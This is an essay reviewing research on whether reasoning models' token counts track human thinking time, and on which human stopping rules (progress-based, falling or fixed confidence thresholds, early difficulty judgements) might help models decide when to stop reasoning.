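Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, tested whether the reasoning tokens improved accuracy. They ran gpt-oss-120b on six of the tasks at several effort settings, including one that removed the trace. Accuracy barely changed on five of the six. They argue that if longer traces reflected the thinking that a harder problem needs, cutting them should have lowered accuracy. They also found that the model wrote about as many tokens to add single-digit numbers as to add double-digit ones, while people took longer over the double-digit sums.

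The first result is a good reason to doubt that the model needed all those tokens, but it is weaker evidence against the correlation itself. Clara, who kept rechecking her answer to the bat-and-ball problem, might recheck hard problems more than easy ones. Her times would then increase with difficulty even if the extra checks never changed an answer. Some tasks were also so easy for reasoning models that there were almost no errors for longer traces to correct.

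Vankov and colleagues suggest that models have just learned a habit. If the training examples pair harder problems with longer solutions, a model can reproduce those lengths without responding to the difficulty itself. In *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qı̄ng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's traces. The distilled models matched people less well than their teachers did, with the average correlation falling from 0.64 to 0.34. If copying long solutions to hard problems were enough, the distilled models should have matched people more closely than this. But small models may just copy poorly, so the result doesn't rule out the habit explanation.

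The second letter, by Dujmović, argued that two systems can behave alike without working alike. In its analogy, a bird and a car both take longer to cover 100 kilometres than ten, which reflects the distance rather than how either one moves. De Varda and colleagues largely accept the point and don't claim that people and models go through the same steps. Hu and Wang describe the replies as defending the match as a regularity that needs explaining, at the level of what a problem requires of any good solver.

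In the third letter, Hu objected that a trace may be "performative scaffolding", text that helps the model produce more text without recording the computation behind the answer. The reply was that traces can predict how long people take even if they don't record that computation. De Varda had already told MIT News that traces often contain errors or nonsense even when the answer is right, and that the real computation probably isn't in language.

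Hu's objection matters more if we treat tokens as a measure of effort. Models often keep writing after they have settled on an answer, and Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* reports that how often they do this depends on the difficulty of the task. A token count therefore includes text written both before and after the model settles on its answer. People's response times also include the time they spend reading the question and pressing a key.

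### Do effort settings change the match?

Hu and Wang asked whether the match depends on how much reasoning a user requests. They ran gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b at low, medium and high effort on six tasks, leaving out the grid puzzles. Within tasks, every correlation with human times was positive, from 0.24 to 0.91, and the average barely changed between settings. Across tasks, the correlation was 0.89 at all three settings. They conclude that a model learns in training how to distribute its tokens across problems, and that the effort setting only sets an upper limit on them.

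The experiment can't support much of that, because the settings hardly changed the length of the traces. On arithmetic, high effort produced about as many tokens as low effort. Hu and Wang had written that an unchanged match would be uninformative if the manipulation failed. Their Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit "no difference" and "some difference", favoured no difference by only about 2.4 to 1, which is inconclusive by the usual standards. On the harder multiple-choice questions that Carlon and colleagues used, the effort settings of the same two models changed trace length a lot, so Hu and Wang's problems may have been too easy for a ceiling to matter.

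Their arithmetic results are more useful. They compared easier and harder sums in four ways, such as two numbers against three, in both digits and words. With two models, that makes 16 comparisons at each of the three effort settings, and the models used more tokens on the harder sums in 47 of the 48. That total overstates the evidence because the three settings produced nearly the same traces, but even 15 or 16 out of 16 is hard to attribute to chance. The result fits badly with Vankov and colleagues' finding on single and double digits, which came from only 12 problems.

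One of the four comparisons also addresses the concern that longer questions might take people longer to read and models longer to restate. Sums that need carrying, like 17 + 5, aren't longer than sums that don't, like 12 + 5. People were reliably slower on carrying sums written in digits, but not on those written in words. The larger model wrote significantly more tokens for carrying sums in digits at every setting, while the smaller model did not show this pattern clearly.

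### Attempts that fail

These comparisons all test whether the problems that take people longer also take models longer. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, separates this from how long each continues once a problem proves hard. A person and a model can find the same problems hard but give up at different points.

Suppose ten people and ten models each try an easy puzzle and a hard one. In both groups, eight solve the easy puzzle and two solve the hard one, with these average durations:

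| | Easy, solved | Easy, failed | Hard, solved | Hard, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60 seconds | 50 seconds | 120 seconds | 90 seconds |
| Models | 2,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 5,000 tokens | 9,000 tokens |

People and models both spend longer on the hard puzzle, so their thinking times would correlate. But on each puzzle, people who fail stop sooner than people who succeed, while models that fail think longer than models that succeed.

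Pooling the puzzles can easily hide this. Across both puzzles, people's successful attempts average 72 seconds and their failed ones 82, because most successes come from the easy puzzle and most failures from the hard one. Wang therefore compared attempts on the same problem, using data that de Varda and colleagues had released.

The main test used 400 ARC puzzles, with 4,091 attempts by people and 1,637 by six open reasoning models. On the same puzzle, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones. The models' failed traces were about 31% longer than their successful ones. Wang's main estimate, from fitting both groups together on a logarithmic scale, is that the ratio of successful to failed duration was about half as large for models as for people (a log difference of −0.66, with a 95% interval from −0.81 to −0.50; e^(−0.66) ≈ 0.52).

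The puzzles that were hard for people were, to a modest degree, also hard for the models. For the five models with enough right and wrong answers to compare, the correlation between trace length and human time across puzzles was 0.16 to 0.30.

### Weaker results on two other tasks

The second task tested physical and social intuitions about short stories. The difference between the groups was in the same direction, at −0.41. The models' failed traces were clearly longer than their successful ones. People's successful attempts were about 10% longer than their failed ones, but that difference could have been due to chance.

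The third task was relational reasoning, where a person judges whether a conclusion follows from statements about how things compare. Successful attempts were longer for both people and models when Wang analysed the two groups separately. But the models' result reversed when he fitted the groups together, and the difference was −0.97, the largest of the three tasks.

The reversal comes from how the joint analysis handles difficulty. It estimates one difficulty level per problem from everyone's attempts, about 13,500 by people and 348 by models, so it mostly removes the effect of what makes a problem slow for people. If a problem is hard only for models, they will write more on it and fail more often, which will look like persistence. Each model also made only five to eight errors on the task. For both reasons, I would not put weight on the −0.97. The grid puzzle result doesn't depend on the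 joint analysis, since people and models go in opposite directions there even when analysed separately.

### Would giving up explain it?

Suppose ten people try a puzzle. Six find the rule after about four minutes, and the other four get nowhere. If those four quit after two minutes, the failed attempts will be shorter than the successful ones. If ten models do equally well on the same puzzle, but the four that fail carry on for ten minutes' worth of tokens, the failed attempts will be longer. The two groups differ only in when the unsuccessful members stop, not in ability or in how hard the puzzle is for them.

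Wang puts this in terms of the value of computation. A person may quit because another minute seems unlikely to help, or because solving the puzzle isn't worth another minute. A model may continue because its training makes a further step look promising, or because training rewarded long traces for their own sake.

Some details fit this account. The gap between people's successful and failed attempts was larger on the hardest puzzles (about 38%) than on the easiest quarter (about 14%), as we would expect if people give up sooner on hard puzzles. The models' failed traces on the grid puzzles had more words like "wait" and "hmm" than successful traces of the same length, and on relational reasoning they had more repetition.

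But people can also fail quickly without giving up. Ana failed the bat-and-ball problem quickly because she was satisfied with a wrong answer. People's times on the grid puzzles also include colouring in the cells, so submitting a half-finished grid takes less time. The fastest quarter of failed attempts had a median of 16 edits, and the slowest quarter had a median of 79. When Wang allowed for the number of edits, the time gap between successful and failed attempts shrank by about half.

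The released data also don't identify the participants. Careful people may take longer on every puzzle and solve more of them, while careless people rush and fail. That would produce the human pattern even if nobody adjusted how long they worked based on their progress.

The model data have a similar gap, because each model attempted each puzzle only once. The analysis therefore compares different models on the same puzzle, and can't show that a single model writes more on the runs it fails. The four models with the most data solved only about 5% to 20% of the grid puzzles, while a fifth model got only four of its 43 scored answers wrong. Models that solve most of these puzzles might behave differently.

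Longer outputs on wrong answers may not be unique to reasoning models either. DeepSeek-V3, which writes no separate reasoning trace, also wrote more when it got relational problems wrong. *How AI agents search* examined agents that look up information and found that correct answers tended to come with shorter, less repetitive traces, though the effects were generally small and did not hold for every agent.

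### Gathering evidence and drawing conclusions

Thinking can also go into different parts of a problem. In *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) designed a game that separates choosing what evidence to collect from working out what it means. The game has four buttons, and each press shows red or green. One button shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. After 2 to 15 presses, the player has to say which button is the odd one out.

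Suppose Ben presses button A twice and sees red both times. By Bayes' rule, the chance that A is the odd one rises from 25% to 52%. If a third press shows green, the chance falls to 18%. Inference is working out these probabilities. The researchers use "sampling" to mean deciding whether to press A again or try B, and they made it harder by blocking some buttons at random.

The 46 people who completed the experiment picked the right button about 61% of the time, roughly the same as the best model, GPT-5 mini. To find out where players lost points, the researchers kept each player's presses but replaced the final choice with the ideal one. They counted any improvement as the loss from poor inference and the remaining gap to a near-ideal player as the loss from poor sampling.

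More reasoning helped the models mainly with inference, where the best of them matched or beat people. It improved their sampling only slightly, and the top quarter of people still chose evidence much better than the models did. In one game, gpt-oss-20b at low effort appeared to stick with the button that had looked best early on, even after the evidence favored another, while at high effort it switched.

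Players couldn't choose when to stop in this game, so it provides no evidence about giving up. But it shows that players with equal scores can have different strengths. A model that has trouble choosing its next piece of evidence may gain little from thinking longer about the evidence it already has.

### When thinking makes people worse

On some tasks, people do better if they don't think too much. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether written reasoning also hurts models on six such tasks from the psychological literature. Written reasoning clearly hurt the models on three of them.

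The first involves strings of letters that follow hidden rules. People study some examples and then judge whether new strings follow the same rules. In a 1976 experiment by Arthur Reber, people told to look for the rules did worse than people who memorised the examples. In Liu and colleagues' version, OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 36.3 percentage points below GPT-4o answering directly. The models differ, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap, but GPT-4o also did worse when asked to reason step by step.

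The second is recognising faces. In 1990 Schooler and Engstler-Schooler showed people a film of a bank robbery and asked some of them to describe the robber's face. Only 38% of them later picked him out of a line-up, compared with 64% of the others. The effect appeared again when many laboratories repeated the experiment in 2014, but its size depended on timing. Describing the face lowered recognition by 16 percentage points when people did it shortly before the line-up, and by only 4 when they did it straight after the film. Models that could process images also matched faces less accurately when they reasoned in words first.

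In the third task, people learn to sort objects into categories with a few exceptions. Those who try to explain the categories as they go tend to focus on a general rule and learn the exceptions more slowly. Models that reasoned in writing also needed more passes through the examples.

On the other three tasks, reasoning had mixed effects on the models. One task was to choose between flats described by long lists of features. People who deliberate may lose track of the details, but a model can look back at the whole list. Human failures seem to be a useful guide to a model's failures only when both have the same cause, such as a pattern that is hard to put into words.

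These models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. There is still some evidence that reasoning can hurt a recent model on a judgement task. *Much Ado about Prompting* tested GPT 5.4 on three tasks that involved sorting text messages from experiments into categories. With only minimal instructions, reasoning raised the model's score on two tasks, by 9.5 and 19.7 points, but lowered it by 11.5 points on the third. With the full coding instructions, reasoning made no significant difference on any task. Nobody has shown that deliberation hurts people on the third task, so this isn't a repeat of Liu and colleagues' test.

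### What a correlation leaves out

A correlation between seconds and tokens shows that many of the same problems are demanding for both people and models. That is useful in practice. For example, Davidson suggests that unusually long traces could flag moderation decisions a person should review.

The correlation between a model's token counts and human response times can't show whether the model stops at the right time. If the model wrote ten times as many tokens on every problem, the correlation would stay the same. A model could therefore correlate perfectly with people and still waste nine-tenths of its reasoning. Even a model that thought for as long as people do might not think for the right amount of time, since people stop too early on some problems and too late on others.

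To get closer to an answer, Wang proposes running the same model on the same problem many times, assigning each run a random token limit, and measuring how often the model is right at each limit. If accuracy kept rising with the limit, the long failures would be a side effect of a policy that works on average. If accuracy levelled off while the traces kept growing, the model would be persisting after it had stopped making progress.

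## Which human stopping rules would help a reasoning model?

Of the stopping rules people seem to use, stopping when progress slows looks the most useful for a reasoning model, especially one that faces many problems it can't solve. Keeping a record of unfinished work helps models on long tasks, but its value for a single line of reasoning is unknown. Nobody appears to have directly tested whether lowering the standard for an answer over time would help a model.

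### Three rules on three problems

Suppose a program asks a model for a trial answer at regular checkpoints and records the model's confidence in that answer. On problem A, the readings are 0.35, 0.50, 0.62, 0.66, 0.67 and 0.67. On problem B, they stay at 0.20. On problem C, they are 0.20, 0.21, 0.20 and 0.21, and then the model finds the trick and the reading jumps to 0.85. Assume for now that the model is well calibrated.

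The program could use a fixed standard of 0.80, a standard that starts at 0.80 and falls by 0.05 at each checkpoint, or a progress rule that stops when the next checkpoint would add less than 0.03:

| | Problem A | Problem B | Problem C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed standard | Never stops | Never stops | Stops at checkpoint 5, with 0.85 |
| Falling standard | Stops at checkpoint 4, with 0.66 | Stops at checkpoint 13, with 0.20 | Stops at checkpoint 5, with 0.85 |
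| Progress rule | Stops at checkpoint 4, with 0.66 | Stops at once, with 0.20 | Stops at once, with 0.20 |

This comparison makes the progress rule look slightly better than it is, because a real program doesn't have the next reading in advance. Unless it can predict the gain, it has to reason for one more checkpoint to measure it, so it would stop at checkpoint 5 on problem A and checkpoint 2 on the others.

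If a right answer is worth 1 and we subtract 0.03 for the reasoning between two checkpoints, the progress rule is equivalent to calculating the value of computation one step ahead. It therefore has the same weakness, which is why it misses the answer to problem C.

The program also has to decide what to do after it stops. If a right answer gains a point and a wrong one loses a point, answering A at 0.66 gains 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.32 on average, while answering B at 0.20 loses 0.60, so the program should answer A and decline B. With the falling standard, it does worse on B because it waits for thirteen checkpoints and then accepts an answer that is probably wrong.

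### When is a fixed standard enough?

A fixed standard is the easiest rule to try, because a program can read a model's confidence from its trial answers. But Min and colleagues tested thresholds from 0.93 to 0.97 with a 7B version of DeepSeek-R1 and found that none worked well on its own. On olympiad mathematics, even strict thresholds cut a lot of reasoning and often failed. On graduate-level science questions, failures became less common only when the rule saved few tokens.

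The right threshold also depends on which signal the program reads. In *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026), the user instead chooses an acceptable error rate, and the method calculates the threshold from about 50 practice problems. An error rate is easier to interpret than a threshold, but a model that never reaches the threshold still reasons until it runs out of tokens.

In some tasks, a fixed standard is the best possible rule. *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) studies models that repeatedly rewrite a program to make it more efficient. After each round, software runs the program and scores it from 0 to 1, and the system keeps the best version so far. Across three models and 50 tasks, most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds, though each round cost about the same.

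Suppose another round raises the best score so far by 0.2 × (1 − best score) on average and carries a penalty of 0.05. At a best score of 0.60, the expected gain is 0.08, so the system should continue. At 0.75, the expected gain equals the penalty, and above that it is smaller. Because the best score can't fall, once another round isn't worth the penalty, no later round will be. The system should therefore stop as soon as its best score reaches 0.75, whichever round it is in.

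Reasoning traces don't fit these conditions as well, because confidence is only an estimate of the answer's quality, and it can fall.

Some methods are named after a human stopping rule but work differently. *Meta-R1* (2025) bases its "satisficing termination" on Simon's work, but it limits the number of reasoning steps according to each problem's difficulty. Simon's house seller stops when an offer is good enough, however many offers have come in, whereas a step limit can stop the model before its answer is good enough.

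### Should a model's standard fall?

The longer people think, the less confidence they seem to require before settling on an answer. Some of their reasons apply to models too. A model whose confidence is still low after 10,000 tokens is probably working on a hard problem, and one about to reach its token limit should give a doubtful answer rather than none. But a model doesn't get tired, and it doesn't have to neglect other tasks as a person does, because the same software can handle many requests at once. Longer thinking mainly uses more computation and keeps the user waiting, and the added burden need not rise sharply as the model continues.

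The closest published test used a rising confidence threshold for stopping. In *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2026) noticed that models become more confident as they reason, even when their reasoning is going wrong. High confidence late in a trace is therefore weaker evidence that the reasoning is right than the same confidence earlier. Their method, CoDE-Stop, starts with a threshold of 0.9, raises it over the first two reasoning steps, and then holds it constant.

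The method's success is hardly evidence against a falling standard, because two steps is a tiny part of a long trace. The observation behind it matters more. Suppose a model's reported confidence rises by 0.02 per checkpoint without its answers getting any better. To keep the real standard constant, the program has to raise the reported standard by 0.02 each time. To lower the real standard by 0.05 per checkpoint, it should lower the reported one by only 0.03. A falling standard could still be right for a model, but copying the human version directly would make it too lenient.

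Testing this would take fairly little compute. Researchers could replay recorded traces with fixed, rising and falling stopping standards, adjust each to use the same average number of tokens, and compare accuracy. They would need to include problems that the model can't solve, because falling and fixed standards differ most on those.

### Stopping when progress slows

Several methods now stop a trace when its progress is poor, though they define progress differently. EAT, for example, waits for the model's uncertainty to level off. CoDE-Stop combines its confidence threshold with a second test. At each step it calculates:

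2 × current confidence − previous confidence

At each step, the program estimates what the next confidence reading would be if confidence kept changing at the same rate. If the estimate is below 0.55, the step counts as a warning. Warnings from early steps carry more weight, and when the weighted total reaches a limit, the program prompts the model for a final answer.

On problem B, the result is always 0.20, so every step after the first produces a warning. On problem A, the results are 0.65, 0.74, 0.70, 0.68 and 0.67, so no step produces one. CoDE-Stop would stop B but keep going on A, because it detects low confidence that isn't improving, but not confidence that stalls at a moderate level.

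Hosseini and colleagues report that CoDE-Stop used 25% to 50% fewer total tokens than full reasoning and balanced accuracy and token use better than earlier methods. They tested four models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics and science. However, much of the benefit may come from the length of the trace rather than the pattern of confidence. The savings nearly disappeared when the researchers rescaled the weights so that long traces no longer accumulated more warnings. Adding a 40-step limit to DEER also reduced wasted reasoning, although CoDE-Stop did better.

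The rule in *Conformal Thinking* sets a minimum confidence that rises as the model uses its tokens. If the model falls below the minimum, it gives up. In a version with room for 12 checkpoints, the minimum at checkpoint t might be:

minimum = 0.80 / (1 + e^(−0.5(t − 6)))

The model gives up on problem B at checkpoint 4, when the minimum reaches 0.22. It gives up on problem C at the same checkpoint, just before it would have found the answer. If its confidence on problem A stays at 0.67, it gives up at checkpoint 10 and discards an answer that is probably right.

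A rule like this is more useful when more of the problems are beyond the model. Wang and colleagues mixed problems that Qwen3-8B could and couldn't solve. When three-quarters were solvable, the minimum added little to an ordinary confidence threshold. When half or more were unsolvable, the threshold alone let many traces run to the token limit, and adding the minimum saved tokens at similar accuracy. A developer would therefore need to know roughly what mixture to expect. The minimum also worked less well when the practice traces were shorter than the real ones.

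### Betting on a trend

Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes*, try to do without practice problems. Their method, CES, treats the trace as a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the signal will be above its slow-moving average. A second gambler bets that the signal will fall. The model answers if the first gambler's money reaches a preset amount, and gives up if the second's does.

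If the user accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm, the gambler has to turn 1 unit into 1/0.05 = 20. If every bet increases the gambler's money by 15%, this takes 22 bets. If the signal has no real tendency to move in the gambler's favour, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, however often the program checks. But this guarantee covers only the signal, so a model that grows steadily more confident in a wrong answer will still give that answer.

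The human rule gives up when confidence stalls, but CES gives up only when confidence falls. CES would therefore not give up on problem B, where confidence stays at exactly 0.20.

Lee and colleagues compared CES with the method in *Conformal Thinking* on three models and four sets of mathematics problems. Full reasoning solved 72.6% of the problems. With at most half the tokens, CES solved 57.4% when its signal was how long the trial answer had stayed the same, compared with 44.1% for the best calibrated rule. When its signal was confidence, CES did worse than the calibrated rule at small budgets. With a fifth of the tokens, for example, CES solved 13.1% and the calibrated rule solved 21.4%.

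Giving up contributed little to these results. When CES could only answer early or continue, it still solved 56.7% with half the tokens, and the best calibrated rule rose to 54.5%. The models could solve most of these problems with full reasoning, so a rule for giving up had more chances to do harm than good.

*State of Thought Enables Endogenous Reasoning* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate method that tracks progress from inside the model. After each sentence, it takes four measurements, including how far the model's internal state has moved and how uncertain the model is. A small controller uses these to decide which earlier sentences the model should see next and whether it should stop. This resembles Nelson and Narens's monitoring and control, although the paper presents it as a way to use the model's own signals, not as a copy of a human rule.

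In the reported tests, the new method generated 62.6% fewer tokens and was more accurate than the average of the methods it was compared with. But that average includes weak methods, one of which solved almost none of the quantitative problems with Llama-3.1-8B. The new method used only 6% fewer tokens than ordinary step-by-step reasoning on the same problems. Its accuracy was about one point higher on each of two mathematics sets and 39 points higher on a set of reading questions. The method both chooses sentences and decides when to stop, so these results don't show how much the stopping rule helped.

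### Can a model tell at the start?

People sometimes judge whether a problem is solvable before they begin. A model that did this well could avoid generating a whole reasoning trace for a problem it would fail, and failed traces tend to be the longest. On the contest problems Hosseini and colleagues used, wrong traces averaged more than 25,000 tokens and correct ones about 12,000.

Suppose a model can solve 80 of 100 problems, using 12,000 tokens on each, and wastes 25,000 tokens on each of the other 20. A quick check before it starts rejects ten of the problems it can't solve and four that it could have solved. Skipping these 14 problems saves 298,000 of 1,460,000 tokens, about a fifth, but loses four right answers. Whether the check is worth using depends on how much a right answer matters compared with the tokens saved.

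It is unclear whether models can make this judgement well enough. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) reports that reasoning models fail to ration computation across questions. Models can detect early that a question lacks necessary information and still keep reasoning, so a good signal to stop would not be enough by itself.

In the closest test based on psychological theory, the model judges how difficult a problem is, rather than whether it can be solved. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) turned the theories of Nelson and Narens and the psychologist John Flavell into step-by-step procedures but did not test those procedures. *Before you &lt;think&gt;, monitor* (Oh, 2025) tested the one based on Flavell's theory with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model not specially trained to reason.

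The model first rates a problem's difficulty from 0 to 1, which sets its token limit:

token limit = 400 + 400 × difficulty

It then chooses one of 20 strategies, writes a solution and rates the solution in four ways. If the average rating is at least 0.85, it stops. Otherwise it tries again, up to three times in all. The difficulty rating controls how much the model may write but doesn't change the 0.85 threshold.

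| Method | Correct out of 659 | Average time | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring first | 497 (75.4%) | 9.6 seconds | 1.3 |
| Write, criticise and revise | 451 (68.4%) | 7.0 seconds | 2.0 |
| Write several answers and check them | 442 (67.1%) | 7.5 seconds | 1.2 |

The improvement may not come from judging difficulty. The 20 strategies came from GPT-4, a stronger model, which had labelled the skills needed for this same set of school mathematics problems, and the other methods had no such list. Oh ran the experiment once and didn't test the difficulty rating separately. The method also attempts every problem, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model can identify which ones to skip.

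### Keeping unfinished work open

People often return to interrupted tasks. No published study appears to have tested whether AI agents show the Zeigarnik or Ovsiankina effect, or whether either effect works as a design rule for them.

There is also some reason to doubt that a model has anything like Lewin's lasting tension. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) found a signal inside models that represents the current goal while they write code. The models maintained this signal by repeatedly rereading the task, not by forming it once and carrying it forward. If the task disappears from the text, nothing may bring the model back to it. The difference from people may be smaller than it sounds, since some psychologists think people also retrieve goals from memory when they need them.

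An assistant can instead use a written record to remember unfinished tasks. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) draws on research into prospective memory, which is remembering to do something later. Suppose Ana asks an assistant to share her slides once her manager approves them. The paper's system, PRO-MEMORY, stores the goal and the condition. It waits when someone mentions revising the slides. Once the approval arrives, it shares them and removes the goal from its list so that it doesn't share them again.

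On a test of such delayed tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.76 out of 1 with PRO-MEMORY and 0.52 without any memory system. PRO-MEMORY cut the share of required actions the model missed from 57% to 25%. The best competing memory system scored 0.73, so most of the gain doesn't depend on PRO-MEMORY's design.

A record doesn't guarantee that the model will act on it. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, gave agents projects with steps that could be finished, blocked or cancelled. They measured how often Qwen3-235B handled a whole project correctly when it didn't reason before each turn:

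| What the agent received | Projects handled correctly |
|---|---|
| The conversation only | 38% |
| An accurate checklist as well | 55% |
| An instruction each turn, such as "already done" | 84% |
| The same instructions, with software blocking forbidden actions | 98% |

In one case, the agent noted that the checklist marked a step as done, then did the step again. This was a failure of control, because the agent had the right information. The differences shrank when the model reasoned before each turn. On the delayed-task test that Bei and colleagues used, showing the record worked at least as well as stronger control, because the software could misjudge whether it was time to act.

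A record can also stop an agent from finishing too soon. In *CarryOn* (2026), the agent keeps a note of at most 128 tokens, with separate fields for what is done, what is still open and what to do next. The instructions include a warning that finishing the planned checks doesn't mean the user's problem is solved.

All of these tasks have several steps or wait for outside events, unlike a single hard mathematics problem. A model could put a mathematics problem aside and come back to it with a short note of what it had tried. The note might help if the old trace keeps leading the model back to a bad idea. The model wouldn't need it to remember its work, because software can save the whole trace and resume it exactly. Researchers could test whether the note helps by comparing a model that continues the trace, starts again without the note, or starts again with it, using the same number of extra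 tokens each time.

### Why copy people at all?

Human feelings can mislead, as Ana's did on the bat-and-ball problem, but a developer can copy the form of a human stopping rule without copying the feeling behind it. For example, a progress rule can use confidence, entropy or agreement between answers. These signals have problems too, and some are similar to the problem with Ana's feeling.

Xiang and colleagues cite human metacognition as their inspiration for asking a model whether it has thought enough. On programming problems, asking this shortened the model's reasoning by more than half with little loss of accuracy. A variant lost much more accuracy in the audit by Nguyen and colleagues, so a rule based on human thinking still needs to be tested on the model that will use it.

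Another objection is that a model can make many attempts at once, while a person has to choose between continuing and starting again. Suppose each attempt has a 40% chance of success within 2,000 tokens and a 60% chance within 10,000, and a program can recognise a right answer. Five independent short attempts use the same number of tokens as one long attempt, but they raise the chance of at least one success from 60% to 92% (1 − 0.6⁵).

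This makes abandoning a slow attempt more attractive, but someone still has to decide when an attempt is too slow. If the problem needs 5,000 tokens of connected reasoning, all five short attempts will fail. Attempts by the same model may also share a mistake, so all five could give the same wrong answer of 10 cents. Parallel attempts therefore change the best stopping point, but the model still needs one. Wang and colleagues leave this case to future work.

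### Would training find better rules by itself?

The strongest objection is that training may produce stopping rules that suit a model better than any psychologists have described. In Huang and colleagues' tests on MATH-500, for example, reinforcement learning without a human stopping rule made a model's reasoning much shorter and did not lower its accuracy.

But training finds a good rule only if the reward favours one, and theory can help by suggesting what to reward. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, based their reward on the value of computation:

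reward = log(chance of the right answer with the reasoning) − log(chance without it) − γ × tokens

Suppose γ is 0.001 and a trace has 500 tokens, so its penalty is 0.5. If the trace raises the chance of the right answer from 40% to 80%, the reward is 0.69 − 0.50 = 0.19. If it raises the chance from 95% to 99%, the reward is 0.04 − 0.50 = −0.46. The 500 tokens are therefore worth using on the hard question but not on the easy one. Oh and Gobet report that models trained this way wrote shorter reasoning for easy problems and longer reasoning for hard ones. However, this reward comes from the theory of the ideal thinker, not from a habit psychologists have observed in people.

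A model trained to decide when to stop can do so without extra checks, but γ reflects the developer's choice of how heavily to penalize further reasoning. A user with an urgent question may want a much higher penalty than one checking a medical dose. A separate stopping rule lets users change the penalty without retraining the model, and lets developers see why a trace ended. It also works on models that the developer can't retrain, if the software can read the necessary signal and interrupt the reasoning.
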